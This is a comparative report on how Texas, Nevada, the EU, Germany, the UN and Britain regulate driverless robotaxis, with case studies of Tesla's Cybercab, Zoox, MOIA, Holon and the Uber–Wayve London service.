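A company that misses the deadline to fix a dangerous fault could therefore keep running for up to 20 more days. California, by contrast, barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways within days of the incidents in November. The Texas department has one faster option. If it suspects a safety problem, it can demand updated documents within five days and suspend a company that doesn't send them, but it must lift the suspension promptly once the documents arrive.

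Police can also ticket a robotaxi for a traffic offense, and the citation goes to the company. The public has been able to file safety complaints online since May, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). The department says it is unlikely to act on complaints that don't meet the serious-injury threshold.

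### The Cybercab in Austin and Dallas

Tesla has held its Texas authorization since 24 May 2026, four days before it needed one. It had been running robotaxis in Austin since June 2025, but those were conventional cars, at first with safety drivers aboard (The Texas Tribune, 2026). By 1 July 2026, it was testing the Cybercab on the city's public roads, according to *Elon Musk’s Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* (Curry, 2026).

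Tesla needed no further state approval to put the new car into service. TxDMV authorizes companies, not models, so Tesla did not have to notify the department in advance, a spokesman said in Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026). Tesla only had to add each car to its list within 30 days. Austin could not block the service because Texas cities may not regulate automated cars.

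Tesla's list held 45 Cybercabs just after the launch. By 17 November it held 773, more than half of Tesla's Texas fleet, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), which notes that a listed car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026) put the total at 1,107 by the end of the month, but riders had logged only 518 of them.

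Dallas became the second city with Cybercabs on about 19 November, and again Tesla needed no new state permission. Its other driverless services, in Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami, still used the Model Y, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. Tesla planned to launch the Cybercab in Miami on 10 December. Florida requires even less than Texas, because a 2019 law lets driverless cars carry passengers without a state permit, though the company must have insurance.

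Tesla has also begun selling the Cybercab to selected customers, at $29,990 plus $299 a month for the driving software (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale*). Texas requires no authorization for a car kept for personal use. The car must still meet the conditions on equipment and federal compliance, but nobody has to sign a statement about them.

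### Nevada's two approvals

Nevada, like California, divides the work between two agencies. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lets companies test automated cars on public roads. State law requires $5 million in insurance or an equivalent deposit before testing starts, and companies must report any traffic incident to the DMV within 10 days, according to *Tesla’s robotaxi plans for Nevada move forward with testing permit*.

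To carry the public, a company also needs a permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority, which regulates ride-hailing. The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 706B* (2026) calls such a business an "autonomous vehicle network company". The Authority has 30 days to issue a permit once it decides an applicant qualifies (Justia's *2021 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2021)), but that decision can take much longer.

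Zoox started testing its robotaxi in Las Vegas on 16 June 2023, on a DMV-approved one-mile loop near its local headquarters, Electrek reported. It later applied to carry passengers in part of Clark County, with no more than 100 vehicles in the first 12 months (Nevada Transportation Authority, *Notice of Application*, 2025). The Authority gave Zoox interim permission to offer free rides and said that a permit for paid rides would follow once the company supplied several outstanding items, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. In September 2025 Zoox opened free rides to the public, with about 50 vehicles and a few fixed stops on the Las Vegas Strip (Fortune, 2025).

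At the end of July 2026, NHTSA allowed Zoox to charge fares once it had state and local approval (Funk and O'Neil, 2026). Zoox seems to have already had Nevada's approval. The Nevada Transportation Authority's 2025 *Order and Permit* found that Zoox had met the terms of its interim approval and granted it a full permit. That would explain why Zoox needed only days to start charging. On 5 August it said that paid rides would begin the following week (Reuters' *Amazon's Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026)), and AutoTechInsight's *Zoox starts paid Las Vegas robo-taxi rides on Aug. 10 after exemption* gives the start date as 10 August. Zoox was charging riders by 24 August, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon’s Zoox starts charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* (2026), which summarised a Wall Street Journal report.

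The state limit of 100 cars is far lower than the federal limit of 2,500 a year, but it applies only for the first 12 months of the permit. Airport service also needed the support of the county's aviation department. With that support, Zoox began carrying passengers between Harry Reid International Airport and the Strip on 3 September (FOX 10 Phoenix's *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*).

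Tesla obtained a testing permit from Nevada's DMV in September 2025, and the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) approved it for paid driverless service in August 2026, along with Waymo and Aviari. Tesla may run up to 5,000 vehicles, 50 times Zoox's first-year limit. By mid-November it had not opened a robotaxi service in the state.

### From first test to first fare

| | Cybercab in Austin | Zoox in Las Vegas |
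|---|---|---|
| On public roads there | By 1 July 2026 | 16 June 2023 |
| First fares | 3 September 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
| Time between them | About two months | About three years and two months |
| State permission | TxDMV authorization and a ride-hailing permit | DMV approval to test and a Transportation Authority permit |
| State limit on the fleet | None | 100 cars in the first 12 months |
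| Chance for the public to object beforehand | None | A published notice and a hearing |
| What the state publishes | The number and models of each company's cars | The application notice and the permit, with some details withheld at Zoox's request |

State law accounts for very little of the difference in time. NHTSA barred Zoox from charging fares until the end of July 2026, and Nevada had already issued its permit by then, so the state's review did not delay paid service. Zoox would not have started charging sooner in Texas, because its rides in Austin were also free until the federal approval. Tesla avoided that wait by certifying the Cybercab itself. Tesla had also run an earlier service in conventional cars, so two months understates its preparation.

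Texas publishes the size of robotaxi fleets, which companies had kept to themselves. On the day the new rules took effect, the state's register listed 42 Tesla robotaxis and 577 from Waymo, the first official count of Tesla's fleet, as Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reported. But TxDMV collects no mileage or crash history, so the register can't be used to judge how safely the cars drive. Tesla's first safety report counts 608,130 miles without a safety monitor in Dallas between January and mid-October, all before the Cybercab arrived there.

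### Are light rules enough?

The case for the Texas approach is that the state has little to add before a launch. NHTSA already judges the equipment, and a state motor vehicle department has no engineers to repeat that work. Robotaxis must also obey the same traffic laws as other vehicles. Lyft and the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, supported the department's rules. Companies can expand quickly under them. Waymo's Texas fleet grew from 577 cars in late May to 1,321 in mid-November.

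Critics answer that nobody outside the company judges whether the software is ready. Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon researcher who criticised Zoox's certification, said in 2025 that Texas left it "entirely up to the companies" to decide when to remove the safety driver. *Tesla robotaxi austin texas law regulation safety*, which quotes him, also reports that Sarah Eckhardt, a state senator who helped revise the law, wanted Tesla to postpone its first Austin launch until the new rules applied. Tesla went ahead that June. The revision only partly addresses Koopman's criticism, because a company must now sign a statement but still doesn't have to show evidence of how its cars drive.

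The evidence on incidents is thin. Axios reported that by early September 2026 Austin had logged 10 incidents or complaints about Tesla's driverless cars and classed seven as safety concerns. They included a car that ran a flashing red light and one that drove the wrong way down a temporary one-way street. On 2 September a pedestrian reported a near miss with an empty Tesla. Almost all of these reports predate the Cybercab's launch, so they are evidence about Tesla's software but not about the effect of removing the controls. The reports also can't be turned into a rate without the mileage, and many people who see a robotaxi make a mistake never call the city.

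There is better evidence of trouble with emergency crews. Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026) quotes a July 2026 letter to the industry in which the head of NHTSA wrote that the agency had "identified a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement". Such interference can be serious without meeting the Texas threshold of a likely serious injury. Austin had asked TxDMV to make companies give cities a 24-hour emergency contact, so that officials could direct robotaxis away from a fire or a crash. The department said it had no authority to require this, although California now requires companies to relay such instructions to their fleets. Tesla trained Austin's emergency crews before the Cybercab launch, but a city has no power to require such training from a less cooperative company.

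## Germany and the European Union: approval before sale

Before a driverless service can start in Germany, a federal authority must approve the vehicle, a state authority must approve the streets where it will run, and a licensing office must approve the carriage of passengers. Texas accepts a company's signed statement that its driverless cars comply with the law. The European Union's type-approval system also doesn't let a manufacturer certify its own vehicle and leave the regulator to object later, as Tesla did with the Cybercab and NHTSA.

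The EU and its member countries divide regulation much as the US federal government and the states do. EU law covers the vehicle, and each country decides whether and where vehicles may run without a driver. But the EU's vehicle rules also cover how the software drives.

### What the EU regulation allows

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the requirements for approving an ADS. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles of every size, but only for these uses:

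- trips within a predefined area, such as a robotaxi service in one city;
- trips along a predefined route with fixed ends, known as hub-to-hub;
- automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself.

A car meant to drive itself anywhere fits none of them.

The regulation indirectly allows a design with no driver's seat. It covers fully automated vehicles, "including" dual mode vehicles, which it defines as having a driver's seat and being drivable by either a person or the software. Other fully automated vehicles therefore need no driver's seat. They may still have a manual mode, limited to 6 km/h, for maintenance or for moving the vehicle after it has stopped itself. The person moving it can stand outside with a remote control, within 10 metres and in direct sight of the vehicle. If a person can drive the vehicle faster than 6 km/h, it counts as dual mode.

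A mode like this would help the fire crews AAMVA worried about when it objected to NHTSA's brake proposal, but the regulation doesn't require it. The regulation does require a way for passengers to request a stop, a question on which NHTSA took no position. If the maker's safety plan relies on remote assistance, the vehicle also needs an audio and video link for passengers and cameras that show staff its interior and surroundings. Remote staff may confirm a manoeuvre that the software proposes while the vehicle is stationary, but they may not drive the vehicle.

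A dual mode vehicle can switch between software and driver only when it is stationary. This weakens an argument raised over GM's petitions, that a steering wheel lets a person take over when the software fails. Nobody can take over a vehicle approved under this regulation while it is moving, so the software has to work without a driver's help even if there is a wheel.

### How a maker proves that the software is safe

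The EU regulation compares an automated vehicle with a human driver, whereas NHTSA compared Zoox's robotaxi with a compliant car. A risk is unreasonable if it has "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services". The maker has to show that no such risk exists, roughly as follows:

1. It defines the ODD and selects traffic scenarios within it. These include ordinary driving, critical situations such as a pedestrian stepping out, and failures of the vehicle's own equipment.
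2. It sets targets for the remaining risk, using accident data where they exist and the performance of competent, careful human drivers.
3. It tests the vehicle against the scenarios, partly in simulation, and shows why the simulation deserves trust.
4. It submits the results with an operating manual and a declaration that the system is free of unreasonable risk.
5. The approval authority, or a test body working for it, assesses this evidence, the company's system for managing safety, and the vehicle's performance in tests.
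6. After approval, the maker reports data on how the vehicles perform in service.

The software must obey the traffic rules of the country where it runs. It must recognise the boundaries of its ODD, including rain, snow, fog and poor light, and bring the vehicle to a safe stop when it reaches one. The list isn't exhaustive, but it omits smoke, so a maker could overlook the hazard that led to Zoox's recall in July. If a collision is unavoidable, the software may not weigh people by their personal characteristics or put those inside the vehicle ahead of those outside.

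A vehicle that carries standing or unbelted passengers should normally keep its acceleration and braking within 2.4 metres per second squared, though it may brake harder in an emergency. At that limit, a shuttle travelling at 50 km/h would need about 40 metres to stop once the brakes take hold.

The regulation also comes closer to setting a pass mark than anything in American law. A footnote suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a maker may justify a different measure. No new service has driven enough to show that it meets such a target. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running 12 hours a day would take about 18 months to complete 10 million hours, and one death or none in that time would prove little. The authority therefore has to judge an argument based on simulation, test drives and accident statistics. A maker can choose which country's authority to apply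 to, and approval in one country is valid in the others, so a lenient authority could accept a weak argument for the whole EU.

### A limit of 1,500 a year, and the exemption for new technologies

To be approved, a vehicle needs an approved ADS and must also meet the EU's rules on steering, brakes, mirrors and much else. Since 2022, a small-series scheme has exempted fully automated vehicles from some of those rules, as long as no more than 1,500 of each type are registered across the EU each year.

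The American cap is higher than the EU's, but a company such as Waymo avoids it by keeping the steering wheel and pedals. Doing this gains a maker much less in Europe, because the EU scheme covers fully automated vehicles with or without a driver's seat.

When the Commission adopted the 2022 regulation, it planned to have rules for unlimited numbers of vehicles ready by July 2024. So far it has lifted the limit only for automated valet parking, starting with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adopted in March. According to the amendment's recitals, valet parking was ready because the technology already existed and United Nations rules now covered the steering and braking of dual mode vehicles. Parking is also a far easier problem, at no more than 30 km/h. Robotaxis and shuttles are still subject to the limit.

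Another route is Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, the EU's general law on approving vehicles. It lets an authority approve a vehicle whose new technology is incompatible with existing rules, if the European Commission agrees. As with the American commercial exemption, approval depends on whether the vehicle is at least as safe as an ordinary one.

| | EU exemption for new technologies (Article 39) | US commercial exemption (Part 555) |
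|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A national approval authority, with the Commission's authorisation | NHTSA |
| What the maker must show | Test results proving at least equivalent safety and environmental protection | On the ground Zoox used, overall safety at least equal to that of a compliant vehicle |
| While the maker waits | The national authority may give provisional approval for its own country, and other countries may accept it | No commercial service |
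| Limit on numbers | None fixed in the law, but the Commission may set one | 2,500 in any 12 months on the same ground |
| Length | At least three years | Up to two years, renewable |
| Effect on the ordinary rules | The Commission must start adapting them | None |

The last row shows an advantage of the European design. NHTSA can grant repeated exemptions without updating a standard, as it could have done with the pedal rule. A drawback of Article 39 for a company in a hurry is that the provisional approval lapses after six months if the Commission refuses.

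Some vehicles don't fit any existing class. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center are developing the U-Shift, a driverless platform that can swap a passenger cabin for a goods container while in service. According to Fischer (2025), German law requires them to classify it as either a passenger or a goods vehicle. Fischer proposes registering it as an "other motor vehicle" until the EU creates a suitable class. The team plans to seek approval for a single vehicle, which suits a prototype but not a fleet.

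### Germany's four steps

Germany legislated a year before the EU did. In its 2021 bill, published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, the government justified a national law by citing the lack of harmonised international rules. The bill limited driverless vehicles to defined operating areas at first. The details are in the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, a 2022 ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr that parliament last amended in May 2026. Germany has therefore allowed robotaxis in principle for years (Kizilirmak, *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, 2026).

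| Step | Who applies or is responsible | Who decides | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating permit | The manufacturer | The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) | Whether the vehicle can drive itself safely |
| Operating area | The vehicle's keeper, usually the transport company | An authority chosen by the state | Where it may do so |
| Technical supervisor | The keeper | Checked as part of the area approval | Who watches over it |
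| Passenger licence | The transport company | The authority that licenses buses and taxis | Whether it may carry the public for money |

The law defines an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive within a defined area without a person, and the definition does not require a steering wheel. The KBA can later suspend or revoke the operating permit.

For the operating area, the state authority checks whether the vehicle can handle the streets there. In June 2026 the association of TÜV companies, which inspect Germany's cars, demonstrated such a check in Berlin with a research car from the Technical University of Munich. Auto Bild's *Autonomes Fahren* compared it to a driving test. Germany thus asks a company to show its vehicle driving on the actual route, which neither NHTSA nor Texas does.

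The technical supervisor is a person who can switch off the ADS and approve manoeuvres it proposes, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. The supervisor need not be in the vehicle and doesn't drive it. If the vehicle stops itself for safety, the supervisor must contact the passengers at once. The role resembles the remote assistance that NHTSA requires of Zoox, but it is required for every autonomous vehicle in regular service, including those with pedals.

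The passenger licence comes under the Passenger Transport Act, which predates robotaxis and has separate categories for taxis, hire cars, bus routes and shared on-demand rides. A free ride in a car with no more than nine seats generally falls outside the Act. The category matters because a city can plan shared rides as part of public transport, while a robotaxi that works like a taxi competes with it. Hamburg is both a city and a state, so it has a say over both streets and passenger transport. On 4 November its transport authority invited eight robotaxi companies to discuss who could operate there and on what conditions, according to Nahverkehr Hamburg's *Treffen mit Robotaxi-Anbietern*. Austin could only have made requests at such a meeting, because state law bars cities there from regulating automated cars.

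Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry's trade association, proposes simpler procedures, fewer duplicate checks and clearer responsibilities. Bitkom represents companies that want to expand, but its objection to duplicate checks is reasonable. The KBA and the state authority both have to consider how the same software handles traffic, and a company that moves to another state has to deal with another authority.

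### Testing is a separate permission

A company that is still developing its software doesn't need to take any of the four steps. It applies to the KBA for a testing permit, which lets it run the vehicle on public roads only for trials and under constant supervision. For an autonomous vehicle, the law requires a technical supervisor on site but not a driver at a wheel, so unlike in California, a shuttle without a driver's seat can qualify from the start of testing.

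These permits are now fairly common for small shuttles. A shuttle called BumbleB received one in November, according to idw's *Erprobungsgenehmigung für automatisiertes Shuttle auf öffentlicher Straße* (2026).

### The Holon shuttle and MOIA's van

In Hamburg, the public transport company Hochbahn has been testing an electric shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals, designed by Holon, a subsidiary of the car-parts maker Benteler. MOIA, a Volkswagen subsidiary, has been testing the ID. Buzz AD there, a version of an ordinary electric van that keeps its manual controls. The van looks almost like the normal model apart from a black hood on the roof, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026).

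| Early December 2026 | Holon shuttle | MOIA's ID. Buzz AD |
|---|---|---|
| Manual controls | None | Kept |
| Stage | Testing, with clearance for trials throughout Germany | Testing |
| Fleet in the Hamburg project | 10 | 10 |
| Safety driver aboard | Yes | Yes |
| Passengers | Hochbahn staff from January 2027 at the earliest, then selected users | Registered users since 15 July 2026 |
| Fares | Not yet carrying the public | Free at launch |

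MOIA opened its rides to people who had registered in advance, according to trend's *VW-Tochter startet Fahrten mit selbstfahrenden Kleinbussen* (2026). The rides were free, according to Popa's *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* (2026). Radio Hamburg reported in *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet* that by 3 December more than 1,000 people could book. Both fleets belong to a project that began in October 2023 with a budget of €52 million, half of it federal money. The partners have extended the project from October 2026 to the end of June 2027.

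Neither vehicle has reached regular driverless service, so nobody yet knows how all four steps work in practice. Holon is months behind MOIA, whereas Zoox was years behind Waymo in California. The missing steering wheel may explain part of Holon's delay, but MOIA's van has a steering wheel and still needs a safety driver. Both companies have to prove their software before they can remove the driver, and Germany requires much the same proof from each.

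Holon has other customers besides Hamburg. Bahnblogstelle's *Bahn entwickelt Projekt mit selbstfahrenden Shuttles weiter* (2026) reported that Deutsche Bahn, the national railway, and RMV, the Frankfurt region's transport association, have switched their autonomous project from cars to Holon shuttles for up to 15 people. They expect to carry passengers in Darmstadt and Offenbach from 2027, according to heise online's *Holon-Shuttles sollen 2027 Fahrgäste in Hessen autonom befördern* (2026). Volkswagen plans to start series production of the ID. Buzz AD in Hanover the same year. If production goes well and the EU limit still applies, Volkswagen could reach it quickly.

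### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026 the vehicle forum of the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) voted for the first worldwide rules on fully automated driving. UN News's *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) announced that the forum had adopted them, but the binding regulation is not yet legally adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. It will be adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement object. It would enter into force the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

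The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some very light vehicles. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), its drafters chose to rely more on a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. This is close to the EU's existing method and has the same weakness, which is that two authorities could interpret the same safety case differently. A group of experts is writing guidance on interpretation that should reduce these differences.

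The older UN rules, like the American standards, assumed that a vehicle had a driver. UNECE's experts reviewed all of them at once, and by June 2026 they had submitted 92 proposed amendments to 88 regulations, according to UNECE's *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The regulation on foot controls is the closest equivalent of the American pedal rule, and the amendment's drafters proposed "to exclude vehicles without manual driving controls" from it, according to UNECE. A list of the regulations up for amendment in June, prepared for the Council of the EU, also includes those on car brakes, steering, mirrors and glazing. NHTSA has not yet published a proposal on mirrors.

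In November 2025 the forum voted unanimously to create two new categories, X and Y, for vehicles with an ADS (UNECE, *RE3*, 2025). Crash protection for category Y was still unsettled in June 2026. The experts also suggested that urban shuttles, such as Holon's, might need their own category.

The countries that will apply the regulation are not yet known. It will bind every party to the 1958 agreement except those that notify the UN that they disagree with it or don't intend to apply it when it takes effect. The EU, Japan and Britain all welcomed the text, so it looks unlikely that the fifth of parties needed to block it will object. Australia belongs to the agreement but issues no type approvals of its own, and its delegate was glad the drafters had allowed for that.

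The United States, Canada and China are outside the 1958 agreement, so UNECE prepared a parallel global technical regulation for them. Countries carry this regulation into their own law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as a framework built on the safety case instead of a single performance measure. American officials said they would publish the draft for public comment, and China was already writing a more detailed national rule based on it. A safety case may be hard to fit into American law, which requires objective standards and has manufacturers certify their own cars. NHTSA could still borrow from the text when it writes its planned performance standards for automated driving.

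In Europe, the UN regulation will make it easier for makers to use one approval in many countries, but it covers only the driving system. A robotaxi maker will still need approval for the rest of the vehicle, and the EU's limit of 1,500 vehicles a year will stay until the Commission lifts it for uses other than parking. A company in Hamburg will also need an approved operating area and a passenger licence.

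## Britain: permits for passenger services without a driver

Britain has offered a permit for driverless passenger services since 15 May 2026. Central government grants it, but a local taxi authority can veto a service that works like a taxi. By October no company had started a driverless service, and London's first robotaxis, which began carrying passengers in September, had a licensed driver behind the wheel. Britain, like the EU, also requires vehicles to be approved before they go on the road, but it has not yet adapted its approval rules to cars without manual controls.

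### Three permissions, one of them in force

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* separates responsibility for the vehicle, the journey and the passengers. Under the first part, the government authorises a vehicle as able to drive itself. A company, probably the maker or the software developer, then becomes its "authorised self-driving entity" and must ensure the vehicle keeps meeting the self-driving standards.

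Some automated vehicles will still need a responsible person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. If there is no user-in-charge, a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" must oversee the journey and detect and respond to any problems. A car with no driver's seat would always need such an operator. Germany's technical supervisor does similar work but is an individual, while the British operator can be a company.

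The third part is the permit for automated passenger services. One company may hold all three roles.

| Part of the Act | What it settles | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle authorisation | Whether the vehicle can drive itself, and which company answers for its driving | Due in the second half of 2027 |
| Operator licence | Who answers for journeys with no user-in-charge | Due in the second half of 2027 |
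| Passenger permit | Whether a company may carry passengers in the vehicle | In force since 15 May 2026 |

The government brought the permits forward so that small pilots could start before the rest of the system was ready. This autumn it was still working on the basis for authorisation. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government unit, took comments until 9 September on a draft statement of the safety principles for automated vehicles.

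### How a pilot works without the rest of the Act

Until 2027, older laws stand in for authorisation. According to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), a company that wants to carry passengers with no safety driver has to do the following:

1. Obtain approval for the vehicle and register it, as for any new car.
2. Obtain a vehicle special order, which exempts the vehicle from particular rules on construction, equipment or use, and sets conditions in return. The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), Britain's type-approval body, issues it.
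3. Have the government list the vehicle as self-driving under a 2018 law. Listing makes the insurer liable for accidents the car causes while driving itself.
4. Obtain a passenger permit from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which already monitors lorry and bus operators.

Any driverless car, even one with a steering wheel and pedals, is likely to need a special order. Regulation 107 of the 1986 construction and use rules restricts leaving a motor vehicle unattended, and a robotaxi is unattended whenever it drives with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's Jaguars need no exemption in the United States but would need one in Britain because the driver's seat is empty.

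The VCA uses the special order to examine how the vehicle drives. The software must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The agency audits the company's processes, assesses its safety case and runs its own spot tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation. It uses the draft UN regulation on automated driving as its benchmark, which was not in force when the department published the guidance. The comparison with a careful driver is not defined numerically, so the agency still has to decide how safe such a driver is and how much evidence is enough.

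The order also limits remote assistance to advice. The company must report safety incidents within 24 hours, and the VCA can require notice before the company changes its software. The government can revoke the order if the company breaks the conditions.

### What the passenger permit requires

In England, the transport secretary grants permits for taxi-like services through the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA). Scottish and Welsh ministers grant them in their own countries, while the transport secretary grants permits for bus-like services throughout Great Britain. Each permit specifies the areas, vehicles and period it covers. While a company operates within those terms, ordinary taxi, private-hire and bus law does not apply to the service.

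**Local consent.** DVSA can't grant a permit for a service like a taxi unless every taxi licensing authority in the area agrees. A service like a bus needs the consent of any public body that controls the local bus network through franchising. In March 2026, only Transport for London (TfL) and Transport for Greater Manchester controlled networks this way. DVSA must also consult the traffic authorities and emergency services that the service is likely to affect substantially, but they have no veto.

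An authority has six weeks to answer a request for consent. If it does not answer, or refuses without written reasons, it counts as having agreed under the Act. A refusal with reasons ends the application, and the legislation gives the company no specific right of appeal. The UK government's guidance to local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), explains that an authority must accept or reject the service as submitted, so any negotiation has to happen before the formal request.

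The Act sets no criteria for the decision. The guidance suggests considering local transport policy, the number of vehicles, and where they will go between rides. It also says authorities need not assess whether the car drives safely, since the VCA and DVSA do that. This gives London far more power than San Francisco or Austin has.

**Accessibility.** Applicants must explain how disabled and older people will book, enter and leave the vehicle, including in an emergency. Under the Act, ministers must consider whether a permit would improve understanding of how to serve these passengers, but they may approve a service that a wheelchair user can't ride. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found that the cars on trial in London were not wheelchair accessible, and that companies planned to remove the driver who might have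 helped. A shuttle designed from scratch could have a ramp and a flat floor, but the approval rules currently obstruct designs without a driver's seat.

Every permit must require the company to publish reports on its service, including what it does for older and disabled passengers and how it protects passengers generally. DVSA also expects the company to report privately, within 24 hours, any collision, fire, injury that needs medical attention, or dangerous event that could reasonably have led to one of these. DVSA expects the company to track its mileage too, including miles driven empty, which should make it possible to calculate incidents per mile. A company can face civil penalties for breaching a permit condition or pretending to have a permit.

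**Duration and fees.** The regulations allow permits of up to five years, but the department expects to limit pilots to 12 to 18 months. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that a company can apply for renewal between six and two months before expiry. The holder of a 12-month permit would have to apply between its sixth and tenth months, with little operating experience. The government isn't charging application fees yet.

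A permit holder may charge fares. The Act defines an automated passenger service as one that carries passengers, without mentioning payment, and the department tells operators to explain their "fare structures" to the public. California and NHTSA both made Zoox treat free and paid rides as separate stages. A British company can start with paid rides, although ministers could presumably restrict fares through a permit condition.

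### Trials with a safety driver

A company that is still developing its software can avoid this process. Under the government's code of practice, first published in 2019, it can test any level of automation on any British road if the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and a driver or operator is ready to take control. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Vehicles Trialling* confirms that trials under the code need no permit, though a vehicle that breaks a construction or lighting rule still needs a special order.

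The person supervising the car is still legally its driver, with the same responsibility as any other driver. The company used to need ordinary taxi, private-hire or bus licences to carry passengers. It can now use a passenger permit for a trial instead, because the Act also covers vehicles in trials meant to develop self-driving. During the pilot period, safety drivers in a taxi-like service must still hold a taxi or private-hire licence.

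Companies with the right licences can therefore charge fares during trials, which they cannot do during tests in California. The older route suits conventional cars, which already have a seat and controls for the driver the licence requires.

### Cars without manual controls

A special order can exempt a purpose-built robotaxi from the 1986 construction and use rules and the 1989 lighting rules. But it does not replace the approval certificate that the car needs before its owner can register it for ordinary use.

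A maker can obtain type approval for a whole model or individual vehicle approval, in which an examiner inspects a single vehicle. The Department for Transport warns that designs without a driver's seat or manual controls are "unlikely to be approvable under the current routes", because the government has yet to adapt the approval regulations. The warning covers both kinds of approval, so individual approval is unlikely to work even for a small fleet of unusual shuttles.

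This leaves registration as a prototype, which needs no approval but allows only restricted uses. The trialling code permits the operator to be outside the vehicle, so a company could presumably register a pod as a prototype, obtain a special order for its missing equipment and test it with someone nearby who can stop and move it. That would help the company develop the pod but would not allow it to run a commercial taxi service.

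| | Wayve's cars in London | Driverless car that keeps its controls | Driverless car without controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle approval | Ordinary approval | Ordinary approval, perhaps with a further stage for added equipment | Unlikely until the rules change; prototypes have restricted uses |
| Special order | Only if the car's equipment breaks a rule | Yes, for the empty driver's seat | Yes, for the empty car and probably for missing equipment |
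| Listing as self-driving | No | Yes | Yes |
| Permission to carry passengers | TfL licences for the operator, driver and car | Passenger permit with TfL's consent | Passenger permit with TfL's consent |
| Fares | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the United States, NHTSA could exempt Zoox from the brake-pedal rule but had no test for its software. The VCA can test the software in Britain, but a special order leaves in place the approval rules that a car without a pedal is likely to fail. The UN amendments that would exempt vehicles without manual controls from the foot-control rules should help once Britain adopts them in its own approval system.

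### The first London services

Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, in electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es. Uber owns and operates the cars, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*, and Wayve supplies the driving software. The cars still have steering wheels and pedals, and a trained driver licensed by TfL supervises each ride. Uber (2026) announced that passengers pay the normal Uber fare and may switch to an ordinary car if the app offers them a Wayve one.

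Transport for London (TfL) approved up to 15 vehicles for one year, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). The Londoner's *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (2026) reported 12 vehicles at launch, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers.

The companies used private-hire licences, which require a human to sit in the driver's seat and stay legally responsible for the whole journey. The Next Web's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) points out that the driver's presence therefore reflects the licence requirement rather than the software's ability. But the requirement doesn't show that the software could manage without a driver either. Wayve's record of how often its drivers have to intervene would be better evidence, and it should be useful in any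 later permit application.

In early September no operator had finished even the first stage of the permit process in London. The government had earlier promised robotaxi services there by the spring. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL was to blame because it would not produce the guidelines companies needed, but The Londoner's interviews also pointed to infighting at TfL and the limits of the technology.

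If TfL doesn't respond to an application within six weeks, the law treats its silence as consent. But TfL can still delay a service without vetoing it. A company's whole application depends on a single yes or no, so the company has good reason to wait until it knows what TfL wants. In October, TfL had still not published its guidance or given a date for it.

Stonham (2026), in *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London*, reported in April that TfL believed no automated vehicle then met its licensing standards. Those standards would not legally bind a driverless service with a permit, but TfL could still cite them in its written reasons for refusing consent.

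The London Assembly Transport Committee wants the government to return the licensing power to TfL. Until then, it wants TfL to weigh road danger, congestion, accessibility and dealings with emergency services before consenting to a permit. It was not convinced that safety studies from American cities apply to London's streets. Asking TfL to weigh road danger overlaps with the VCA's work, and TfL has less technical evidence. The committee's case is stronger on congestion, because a car can drive safely and still hold up a bus by hesitating at a junction, and TfL runs the bus network.

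Waymo may be the first to test the new process. It was trying out left-hand-drive Jaguar I-Paces in the City of London in March, and has signalled that its London service may run without a driver from the start. Fortune (2026) reported that the Chinese company Baidu also plans to join the pilots, with Uber and Lyft.

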